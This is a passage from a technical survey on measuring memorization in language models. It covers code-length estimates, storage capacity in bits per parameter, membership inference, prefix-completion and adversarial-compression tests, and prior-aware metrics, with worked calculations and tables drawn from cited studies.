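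The derivation ignores the extra bit a receiver would need to know which of the two models the sender used, and the possibility that a blend of the two might predict better than either. More importantly, both code lengths are only upper estimates, so the difference between them can be wrong in either direction. It is too high if only the target model has learned a rule that produces the text, as with the digits of 2^100. If the reference model has also stored the text, the estimate leaves out memorization that did occur.

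### What the floor at zero does to noise

Two models trained on similar data will differ slightly, by chance, in how well they predict a text that neither has stored. Over many texts these differences should average out, but the floor at zero prevents this because it removes the negative differences and keeps the positive ones.

Suppose the difference in code length between two equally good models follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 bits per text. If negative differences are set to zero, the average is 10/√(2π), or about 4 bits per text. Over a million texts, that adds up to 4 million bits of apparent memory in a model that may have stored nothing. Running the same calculation on held-out texts would reveal the problem, because they would also average about 4 bits each. Averaging the signed differences before applying the floor at zero avoids it.

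The effect grows if the floor applies to each token separately. If the target saves 5 bits on one token, loses 5 on the next, saves 3 and then loses 3, the net saving is zero, but the positive parts add up to 8 bits. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which uses token-level scores of this kind, notes that a positive score can come from better modeling of reusable structure, exposure to the text, or both.

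### How much a model can hold

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues needed data with exactly known reference probabilities and nothing to generalize. They generated random sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly from 2,048 symbols. Encoding a token therefore takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and encoding a sequence takes 704. Knowing some of the sequences doesn't help predict the others, so a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only if it has stored information about that sequence.

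Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters on datasets of increasing size. Each model completely memorized datasets that were small enough. As the dataset grew, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. Their largest model, with 6.86 million parameters, held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. If it were trained on twice as many sequences, it should still hold about 25 million bits, or on average half of each sequence.

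Across models, the plateau was close to 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 when each parameter was stored in 16 bits and 3.83 when it was stored in 32. Doubling the storage raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits hold no retrievable data. Morris and colleagues also tested the estimate by changing the length of the sequences and the number of symbols. They predicted that a model would memorize the whole dataset if it fit within the model's capacity, and would otherwise memorize as much as that capacity allowed. The average error was under 2%.

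The figure is specific to this task, and it is a lower bound because better training might let a model store more. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model could store, using invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The first five carry about 47 bits per person. The place of work adds no further bits per person because it follows from the employer. The wording varied between copies of a biography, so the models had to store the facts rather than one fixed text.

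Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw every fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The rest of the training data mattered even more. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless for the task and each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. Whether a model will store a particular fact therefore depends heavily on repetition and is hard to predict from the model's total capacity.

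In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings to reach the models' true capacity. They showed their own models random facts, each a subject, a relation and an object, up to 40,000 times and required perfect recall. For each of six datasets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest model that recalled every fact stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

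The number of bits per parameter depends heavily on which parameters Basareh and colleagues count. In their largest experiment, the facts amounted to about 700,000 bits, and 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every entity and relation. Dividing by only the other 4,617 parameters would give around 150 bits per parameter, far more than the space each one takes up. They found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but the embedding table grows in proportion to the number of facts, so the figure for the whole model stays near 2 bits per parameter.

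Their objection to the 3.6 figure has some merit, because Morris and colleagues trained every model for a fixed number of steps, so models saw each sequence in a large dataset less often. But Morris and colleagues used the highest total across all dataset sizes, which limits the effect of a few undertrained runs.

The lowest estimates are in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues trained models on random strings of 100 binary digits, some far more frequent than others. They counted all 100 bits of a string as memorized if the model predicted at least 90% of its digits correctly, and none otherwise. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, counted every bit saved. Song and Ye used random labels and a small model trained for arithmetic.

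| Study | What the model had to store | What counted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Every bit saved | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | Fewest bits consistent with the model's accuracy | 2 at 1,000 exposures, 1 at 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts as three-part entries | Datasets recalled without error | 2.04 to 2.19 in the larger datasets |
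| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | Strings predicted with 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Every bit saved | 0.785 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about seven, but nearly all of these studies found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the total number of parameters. No single number of bits per parameter holds for every kind of data and training.

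Models learn something reusable even from random strings. Partway through training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The old strings contained no information about the new ones, so the models must have become better at storing strings.

### Web text, where models can also generalize

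Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They again used sequences of 64 tokens, and removed duplicates a second time because cutting pages to that length made 1% to 2% of the sequences identical. This time a saving could come from memorization or from learning English, so the choice of reference model mattered. Their main reference was a model of the same size trained on the whole collection. They also used an "oracle", the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation data, and this model could be much larger.

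Unintended memorization rose with model size but fell once the dataset outgrew the model's capacity. In one model, nearly all of the most memorized texts contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the collection. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that texts in odd formats had the highest counterfactual memorization scores.

Test loss, the average code length on held-out text, followed a pattern called double descent, in which a model's performance on new data improves, gets worse, then improves again. Test loss rose as the dataset grew toward the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with too little room to store every text separately has to save space by encoding what the texts have in common. This plausibly explains the timing, but they did not test it separately from other effects of adding data.

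Morris and colleagues also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly. With very small datasets, the models completed every training sequence. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell toward the rate on 10,000 test sequences the models had never seen, which was above zero. They conclude that generalization explains all the successful extractions from their largest datasets. This conclusion holds for an average over carefully deduplicated text. In an ordinary collection, some passages appear hundreds of times, and a model may well memorize those.

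The extraction result is important because, unlike the fall in unintended memorization, it does not depend on a reference model. Part of that fall follows from the design. The main reference model was trained on the whole collection, including the target's own training texts. As the target's dataset grows toward the whole collection, the two models' training data become nearly the same, so their predictions must converge and the estimate must approach zero, however much both have stored. The oracle avoids this problem, but a small model's score can then fall to zero even on a text it has partly memorized, because it predicts most text worse than a large model does.

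### Choosing the reference model

The target model encodes the text in 120 bits. A weak reference model might use 200 bits, a good one 135 and a very large one 110. The unintended memorization is then 80, 15 or 0 bits, although the target model is the same in each case. None of the three is the correct reference in general, because the process that generates web text is unknown.

A common reference for a fine-tuned model is the same model before fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that this reference accounts for grammar and general knowledge but not for anything the model could learn from the task. Suppose that after fine-tuning on hospital letters, a model needs 34 fewer bits for a letter in the training data and 30 fewer for letters it has never seen. Most of the 34-bit saving then comes from having learned how hospital letters are written, and only about 4 bits are specific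 to the training letter, although a comparison with the original model alone would count all 34 as memorization.

A reference model trained on other letters from the same hospital would account for this directly. It is similar to the retrained model used to measure counterfactual memorization, and it has the same weakness. If the other letters include a near-copy of the one being tested, the reference model will have stored that copy.

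The ideal reference, the true process itself, is available only for artificial data. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, made up a language with 60 words in six classes of ten, called A, B, C, D, E and U. A sentence consists of one word from each of the classes A to E, in that order, with a U word at either the beginning or the end. A model that has learned nothing gives all 60 words the same probability in each of the six positions, so a sentence costs

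6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but has no information about which sentences were in its training data, needs one bit for the position of the U word and log₂ 10 bits for each word:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

Learning the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits per sentence, the most that generalization can save. If the average code length of the training sentences falls below 20.93 bits, the model must have stored something about them.

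The training data contained a million different sentences, half of all those the grammar allows. A model that had memorized them perfectly, and gave each the same probability, would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence. That is only one bit fewer than a model that had learned just the grammar and gave every grammatical sentence the same probability. Measured against the uniform reference, the first model would appear to have memorized 15.51 bits per sentence, but 14.51 of them come from the grammar.

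### Whether models fill up before they generalize

In the 2025 version of their paper, Morris and colleagues wrote that models memorize until their capacity is full, at which point "grokking" begins. Grokking usually means that a model first fits its training data and only much later in the same training run begins to do well on new cases. The 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the claim about capacity but drops the word "grokking". This is an improvement, because the evidence comes from comparing separate models trained on datasets of different sizes, which does not show the order in which any one model learned things.

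Wang and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on their artificial language and regularly measured the code lengths of training and held-out sentences. Early in training, both fell together toward 20.93 bits in all three models. The smallest model then stayed near that value. In the two larger models, the code length of training sentences fell below what the grammar alone could explain, while that of held-out sentences rose. By the end, the largest model gave almost every training sentence a shorter code than almost every held-out one. The larger models generalized before they memorized, and the result was the same in three repetitions with different random data.

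This contradicts the idea that a model must reach its capacity before it starts to generalize during training. The implications for dataset size are less clear. The largest model had roughly 200,000 parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could hold about 700,000 bits. If each sentence is counted separately at 20.93 bits, a million sentences come to 21 million bits. That is far above the model's capacity, so Morris and colleagues would also expect it to generalize. But the sentences overlap heavily. Each sequence of words from A to E appears in 20 of them, and a list of which sequences were in the training data takes only about 100,000 bits, which would fit easily within the model's capacity.

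Song and Ye tested the role of capacity more directly. They trained small models to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime number p. A model that stores the answers without learning the rule needs about log₂(p + 2) bits for each training problem, because the vocabulary contains the p numbers and two symbols. For p = 113, the 6,328 training problems require about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, so a model should need about 55,000 parameters to store all the answers.

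Song and Ye found that delayed generalization (grokking) began only near the model size at which storing random answers became faster than learning to divide. Smaller models generalized without delay, even when their capacity was well above what the data required, which suggests that spare capacity alone does not lead models to memorize first.

The speed of storage depended on how full the model would be. If f is the number of bits to be stored divided by the model's capacity, the number of passes through the data was about

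12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

A dataset that takes up half of a model's capacity therefore needs about 3,100 passes, while one that takes up a tenth needs about 37. A model with a little spare room could store all the answers, but it finds the rule before it has finished. A much larger model stores the answers so quickly that it fits the training data before it has found the rule. (The sizes at which the two speeds cross did not match the start of grokking exactly, and the time needed to learn division may include some memorization.)

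These results are consistent with Morris and colleagues' view that more data relative to capacity favours generalization, but they do not support a switch at the point where capacity runs out. Both results come from small models and simple rules, whereas web text contains thousands of patterns of varying difficulty. A large model may be generalizing about some of these patterns while it memorizes examples of others.

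### Recognizing training texts by their loss

If a model holds few bits about each text, it should also be hard to tell which texts it trained on. Membership inference is the attempt to do so. The simplest method guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well this works:

F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

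F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of training texts the method finds. It is 0.5 for random guessing here and 1 for perfect detection. The ratio r is dataset size divided by capacity. The paper prints this ratio inverted, but with these constants that would make training texts easiest to recognize in the largest datasets. With dataset size on top, r values of about 12, 48 and 107 give F1 scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and these r values are proportional to the dataset sizes the paper lists for those scores.

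Morris and colleagues fitted the formula on small models, then tested it on two larger ones.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
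| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The predictions are accurate when scores are close to perfect or close to chance. The two predictions in between are too high by about 4 and 9 percentage points. Still, the formula was fitted to models with at most 20 million parameters, and it captured the main trend for one nearly 80 times as large.

The last row for each model corresponds to about 7 training tokens per parameter. Developers commonly use 20 or many more, and at 20 the formula gives a score indistinguishable from 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) show in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that a better method can still detect some training texts at that ratio. They trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters for a single pass over 20 tokens per parameter. For each size, they trained 128 reference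 models on random halves of a larger collection. They compared the target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models trained with and without that text.

Their AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so chance is again 0.5. The AUC did not change steadily with model size, as the model with 85 million parameters had the highest value and the one with 489 million the lowest. Repetition raised the AUC considerably, from 0.620 to 0.744, when Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

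The formula therefore describes a simple method that uses only the target model's loss, applied to an average text. A model can still hold information about its training texts when the score is near 0.5. The loss on a text depends mostly on how predictable the text is, and detection improves when comparison with reference models removes much of that variation. Detection can also be better for texts that leave a much larger trace than average.

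### What capacity implies for benchmarks

The same averages can be misleading for large models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit per 500 tokens. Such a model can have stored at most a tiny part of its corpus word for word, so most of its ability with ordinary text must come from patterns shared by many documents.

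It does not follow that the model has no room for a benchmark. The test set of MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, consists of 5,000 problems with worked solutions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, put its length at about 1.4 million tokens. If a reference model needs 5 bits per token, storing the entire test set takes about 7 million bits:

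7 million / 29 billion ≈ 0.02% of capacity

The 5 bits per token are an assumption, but the conclusion holds even at 11 bits per token, as for the random sequences, since the test set would still take up only about 0.05% of capacity. Storing only the final answers would take far less. If each answer takes 20 bits, all 5,000 take 100,000 bits, which a model with 30,000 parameters could hold.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most about 7 million parameters, so the calculation extrapolates to a model more than a thousand times larger. Bits per parameter might change with scale, and other experiments gave lower values even for small models. But even at 0.5 bits per parameter, the lowest estimate in the table above, the 8-billion-parameter model in the example would hold 4 billion bits, and the MATH test set would take up less than 0.2% of them.

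A model therefore has enough capacity to memorize a benchmark. Whether it does depends on how often the problems appear in its training data, when they appear, and what other data takes up capacity. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, reducing exposures tenfold halved the number of facts stored per parameter, even without junk data. A model may retain almost nothing of a problem that appears once in 15 trillion tokens, but it may memorize all of one that was copied across hundreds of websites.

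## Tests that need only the finished model

A model's capacity limits how much it could have stored, but does not show whether it stored a particular text. Researchers who have only the finished model can test for this by prompting it and, if its developer has published the parameters, by calculating the probability it assigns to any output.

### Prefix completion

The usual test for verbatim reproduction is prefix completion. The model receives the opening of a training text and continues it with the most probable token at each step. The text counts as memorized if the output matches the original ending exactly. According to Satvaty and colleagues, most researchers use 50 tokens each for the opening and the ending.

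This test misses texts that a model has almost stored. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 tokens in an ending a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the other token 0.45 and a rival token 0.50. The model outputs the rival, so the text fails the test. If the tester instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the model would produce the exact ending in about 27% of attempts. A changed comma also counts as a failure. Satvaty and colleagues cite work by Ippolito and colleagues in which accepting close matches could double the amount of memorization found. A model trained to refuse to quote a text also fails the test, even if its parameters still store the text.

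Short endings cause the opposite error, because a model can often guess them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens in OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They prompted it with the 50-token openings of 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after training ended. With ten-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so guessing could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, and the single later passage behind the 0.04% matched text in the training data.

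### Copies, patterns and everything else

Even a long match can come from continuing a pattern. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted every 64-token sequence that the Pythia models could complete from its first 32 tokens into three groups. Recited sequences had at least six copies in the training data. Reconstructed sequences had fewer copies but followed a repeating or counting pattern. Recollected sequences were the rest. One reconstructed sequence was the numbers from 181 to 202, and another listed the seasons of a Turkish football league from 1970–71 onward.

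| Type | Sequences completed by the 70-million-parameter model | Sequences completed by the 12-billion-parameter model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstructed | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollected | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

The smallest model could already continue many of the simple patterns, so larger models had less to gain there. Larger models mostly added text they had to store, or patterns too complicated for the researchers' rules to recognize.

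By these counts, patterns make up only 3% of the sequences that the largest model completed. The true share must be higher, because a template with six or more copies counts as recited and the rules cover only repetition and counting. Much of the recollected code also followed templates, such as a series of nearly identical functions numbered 5, 6 and so on. Much of the recollected prose was legal or biblical, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that it differs only slightly from common text.

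(For the largest model, the paper prints a reconstructed share of 4.10%, which does not match its own counts. It interprets an apparent jump from 3.01% late in training as a possible breakthrough in learning complex templates. The counts give 2.95%, so there was no jump.)

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) checked whether the three types correspond to different processes inside the model. They used attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The weights for a 64-token sequence form grids, and the researchers trained small image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's type from them. When the classes were the original three types plus sequences the model could not complete, the networks' F1 score on the hardest class was 64.7%. Recollected sequences were the ones they often misclassified.

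The score rose to 89.0% when the researchers used only two types of completed sequence. A sequence is "guessed" if its opening largely determines its ending, for example because the ending repeats parts of the opening, and "recalled" otherwise. Some of the improvement comes from having fewer classes to confuse. Merging recited and recollected sequences alone, with the original narrow definition of a pattern, already gave 87.7%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recollection is not a separate process, but it does little to show where guessing ends. Dentan and colleagues tested only Pythia models.

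### The shortest prompt that produces a text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, object that prefix completion is easy to evade and that testers need held-out data to choose the lengths of the opening and the ending. They propose looking for the shortest prompt of any kind that makes the model output a text exactly. The adversarial compression ratio is

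ACR(y) = number of tokens in y / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces y

A text from the training data counts as memorized if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above a threshold τ, set to 1. If the shortest prompt for a 30-token quotation has 6 tokens, the ratio is 30/6 = 5, and the quotation counts as memorized. If the shortest prompt has 40 tokens, the ratio is 0.75, and the quotation does not count as memorized. The idea is that when a prompt is much shorter than the text it produces, the rest of the text must come from the model's parameters.

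Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Schwarzschild and colleagues use an automatic search for short ones. They tested Pythia-1.4B on several kinds of text:

| Text | Average ratio | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11% |
| News sentences published after training | not given as a number | 0% |
| Random tokens | not given as a number | 0% |

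Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data scored between the famous quotations and the news. Those that passed tended to be stock sentences that appear on many websites. The ratio dropped for paraphrases, which suggests that it mostly measures storage of exact wording rather than ideas. Larger Pythia models had higher ratios on the famous quotations.

The result for random tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was almost certain from counting alone. Each prompt produces one output, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as there are prompts with fewer than ten tokens. So at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, and the researchers tested 100 strings.

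Ordinary sentences have no such guarantee because they are far more predictable. If a model needs 4 bits per token for ordinary English, a 23-token sentence contains 92 bits. A prompt token can carry up to log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so six of them can hold the whole sentence. This doesn't prove that every such sentence has a six-token prompt, but counting can't rule it out. The news sentences are therefore the more useful control. However, their result depends on the quality of the search, and a better one might find short prompts for sentences the model has never seen.

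### What a high or low ratio leaves open

Cooper and colleagues found such a case when they ran a modified version of the test on Llama 2 13B. They used a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. A 22-token prompt produced the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. For a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a 14-token prompt produced 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21.

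The counterexample is limited because the ratio is barely above 1 and Cooper and colleagues had relaxed the condition for success. They required the geometric mean of the token probabilities to be at least 0.9, which guarantees only that random sampling would produce the full remark in about 9% of attempts. They made the change because, in 11 of their 16 runs, the original software had counted prompts as successful that did not reproduce the text when the model generated output.

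The prompt for Brunson's remark also contained several of its words. An example from Schwarzschild and colleagues has the same problem, since its four-token prompt for Hamlet's "To be or not to be" line includes "to be". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each word it shares with the text. A penalty of one token would disqualify Brunson's remark and leave Gretzky's line unaffected, but they have not tested the penalty as a general measure.

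A more basic objection is that a model can achieve a high ratio by following a rule. A chat model can follow the request "count from 1 to 1000". If the request takes 8 tokens and the answer 2,000, the ratio is 250, although the model need not have stored the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this example and reply that such requests fall outside their purpose, which is to help decide copyright disputes about creative works. Their reply is reasonable for a novel, which no short rule can generate. But a high ratio cannot separate memorization from competence in arithmetic or programming, where the distinction matters most for interpreting test scores.

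A low ratio is also hard to interpret because the search may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio is only a lower limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different search method. It found slightly longer prompts, but the four main kinds of text ranked in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to be a quirk of one method. The model may still contain a text that has a low ratio.

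The ratio also does not account for how predictable a text is. Two 30-token texts that each need a 10-token prompt both score 3, even if one is a cliché and the other a list of unusual names. Unintended memorization corrects for this by subtracting what a reference model could predict. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow a similar correction by letting the threshold vary from text to text. The threshold could be the compression ratio that an ordinary file compressor achieves, or one based on a language model that has certainly never seen the text. When they used a compressor designed for short strings, far fewer texts counted as memorized. They kept the threshold at 1 for their main results because they consider it practical and easy to explain in court.

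The first of their two arguments against using the model's own probabilities is that a developer can change perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, without changing what the model outputs. If a model gives every token in a 30-token quotation a probability of 0.9, the code length is 4.6 bits. If the developer flattens the probabilities so that each correct token gets 0.5 and remains the most probable, the code length rises to 30 bits, but the model still recites the quotation. This is a serious problem when a developer has a reason to hide memorization, but it matters less to researchers who have the original parameters.

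A good general compressor gives low code lengths to all typical text, whether or not it has stored that text. Comparing two code lengths instead of relying on one can remove much of this effect.

### Comparing an ending with its usual probability

The prior-aware measure makes such a comparison within one model. It divides the probability of an ending after its own opening by the ending's average probability after unrelated openings. Write p for the opening and s for the ending. Bayes' rule gives

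P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) / P(p)

An ending can therefore have a high probability after its opening because it is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large. It can also have a high probability because the two tend to occur together, which makes P(p | s) large compared with P(p). Dividing both sides by P(s) leaves only the second reason:

P(s | p) / P(s) = P(p | s) / P(p)

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the opening and the ending:

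log₂ [P(s | p) / P(s)] = log₂ [P(p, s) / (P(p) × P(s))]

The pointwise mutual information between an opening and an ending is the number of bits that knowing the opening saves in encoding that ending. Its average over all pairs of openings and endings, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is ordinary mutual information.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* illustrates the idea with the opening "The murder was committed by" and the ending "John Doe", a common placeholder name. Suppose the model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.04 after this opening and an average of 0.01 after unrelated ones. The ratio is 4, or 2 bits. Suppose the model also gives a rare surname a probability of 0.04 after another opening, but an average of 0.00001 after unrelated ones. The ratio is then 4,000, or about 12 bits. A test based only on the probability after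 the opening would give both names the same score, but with a threshold of, for example, 10, the prior-aware measure counts only the rare surname as memorized.

The researchers estimated the average by sampling 5,000 random openings from the training data and calculating the probability of the ending after each. This needs no retraining, but it can be unreliable when only a few openings lead to the ending. If one opening in 100,000 makes the ending almost certain, the true average is at least about 0.00001, but a sample of 5,000 has a 95% chance of containing no such opening. The estimated average could then be far too low, and the ratio far too high.

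The threshold is another weak point. The researchers set it separately for each model as the average ratio for phrases they considered easy to predict, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". They used only seven short phrases and five longer passages. The method also does not guarantee a particular false positive rate.

### How well the prior-aware measure works

The researchers compared their measure with counterfactual memorization on 50 pairs of openings and endings from Wikipedia text. The endings were names that occur in the collection between once ("Starlicide") and about 500 times ("United States of America"). For each pair, they retrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model without that pair but kept the name's other occurrences. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71.

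This is encouraging, but the two scores are not independent. Each subtracts a different baseline from the full model's log-probability of the ending given its opening. If that log-probability and the two baselines varied independently and by equal amounts, the scores would still have a correlation of 0.5. The researchers recommend the measure for ranking texts, not as a direct replacement for retraining.

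They then applied it to OPT and Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. They selected sequences that would count as memorized under a simpler test, which requires the ending to have a probability above 0.01 (for four-token names) or 0.0001 (for 50-token endings). In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of these sequences failed the prior-aware test, with the highest failure rates for names. About 40% failed even among sequences that occur only once in the training data. The share that passed generally fell as models grew. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models reproduce more text by generalizing from common material.

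That conclusion goes further than the evidence. One of the low-scoring examples is the name Leon Jaworski after the words "special prosecutor". He is well known from the Watergate affair, but no rule produces his name, so a model that supplies it must have stored it. A low ratio shows that the ending is not tied to one particular opening, but the model may still have memorized it from many documents. The numbers are also small for long endings, with only 4 to 29 of the 50-token sequences passing when the researchers varied the threshold in the OPT models.

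Text that appears often can also get a high score. The high-scoring examples include a shop's returns policy and other standard text repeated word for word on many websites. Such text nearly always follows the same opening, so its average probability after unrelated openings is low.

### When the opening explains the ending

The prior-aware measure does not show why an opening makes its ending likely. After "2^100 =", the digits of the answer take close to zero bits to encode, but after an unrelated opening they take about 103. The pointwise mutual information is therefore about 103 bits, whether the model calculated the number or stored it. A counting sequence also has high pointwise mutual information, because the numbers from 192 to 202 are likely after 181 to 191 and very unlikely after a recipe.

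Meaning can have the same effect in ordinary prose. The average of 0.01 for "John Doe" in the example was too high, because recipes and football reports hardly ever continue with that name. If the true average were 0.00001, "John Doe" would have a ratio of 4,000, the same as the rare surname. Most of the increase could arise simply because a person's name fits after "The murder was committed by". Sampling unrelated openings corrects for how common an ending is in general, but not for how well it fits the subject and grammar of its own opening.

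A better comparison would use texts that resemble the one under test and that the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues propose a general method for this. They apply the same test to many such control texts and see how often a control scores at least as high as the candidate:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

If 4 of 5,000 controls do so, the p-value is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. If the controls are unseen and similar to the candidate, an unseen text would get a result this extreme about once in a thousand tries.

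Comparing a text with controls works for rule-based text because the rule raises the controls' scores too. For example, other counting sequences would be suitable controls for the numbers from 1 to 1000, and a model that can count would continue them equally well. Repeating a passage on request is also not evidence that the model has stored it. When Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage, it did so exactly for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of later ones.

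The method also corrects prefix completion's bias toward short endings. On the Wikipedia passages, Cooper and colleagues scored each ending by its probability and set the threshold so that about 0.1% of unseen passages would exceed it. To count as memorized, a ten-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 and a 50-token ending needed one above 0.0000089. After they subtracted the expected false positives, 1.06% of the training passages counted as memorized with ten-token endings and 2.64% with 50-token endings. With prefix completion, the rates were 7.54% for short endings and 0.74% for long ones.

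For single books, they compared an older book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer one by the same author. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they calculated the probability of each 50-token stretch given the 50 tokens before it. The threshold was the highest probability in the newer novel, excluding its quotations from older works. Stretches above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book consisted of stretches that the model would be 95% likely to output word for word within 100,000 attempts. A model can therefore hold a great deal of information about passages it would almost never output. For a thriller called *Killer Instinct*, only one stretch exceeded the threshold.

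The thresholds for the different books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The best-predicted 50-token stretches of the newer books took about 70 to 90 bits, so a stretch of an older book counted as memorized if it took fewer bits than the threshold.

The result depends on how closely the controls match the text being tested. *The Da Vinci Code* has been popular for two decades, so the training data probably also contain reviews, summaries and discussions of it. These could help a model predict names and plot details even if it never saw the novel itself, and the training data would contain no such material about a newer book. Wikipedia articles written after training have a similar problem if they concern new people and events. Some texts have no close controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new ones.

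Near-copies also complicate what counts as unseen. Cooper and colleagues treat a text as part of the training data if the data contain a close variant of it. Liu and colleagues first deleted only exact copies, which does not make a passage unseen under that definition. This objection is much weaker for the passages their models could still complete after the five-token filter.

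## Measuring what training taught that carries over to new data

During training, researchers can measure how much of what a model learns carries over to new text by recording the code length of each item just before the model trains on it, while the item is still new to the model. If code lengths fall as training proceeds, the earlier items must have helped the model predict the later ones. Tests on a finished model can show that it has stored a text, but they do not measure how much its learning applies to other texts.

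Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses code lengths to choose between models. The best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting the bits for the model as well as the bits for the data. In a two-part code, a sender first transmits the model's parameters θ and then the data, encoded with that model:

two-part code length = min over θ of [L(θ) − log₂ P_θ(data)]

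Here L(θ) is the number of bits needed to transmit the parameters. Suppose the data are 1,000 yes/no labels, and the receiver already has the questions. Without a model, the labels take 1,000 bits. If a 60-bit rule determines every label, the total is 60 bits. If the rule is right only 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes 469 more bits, for a total of about 529. A model that lists the labels takes 1,000 bits to transmit, so memorizing them saves nothing.

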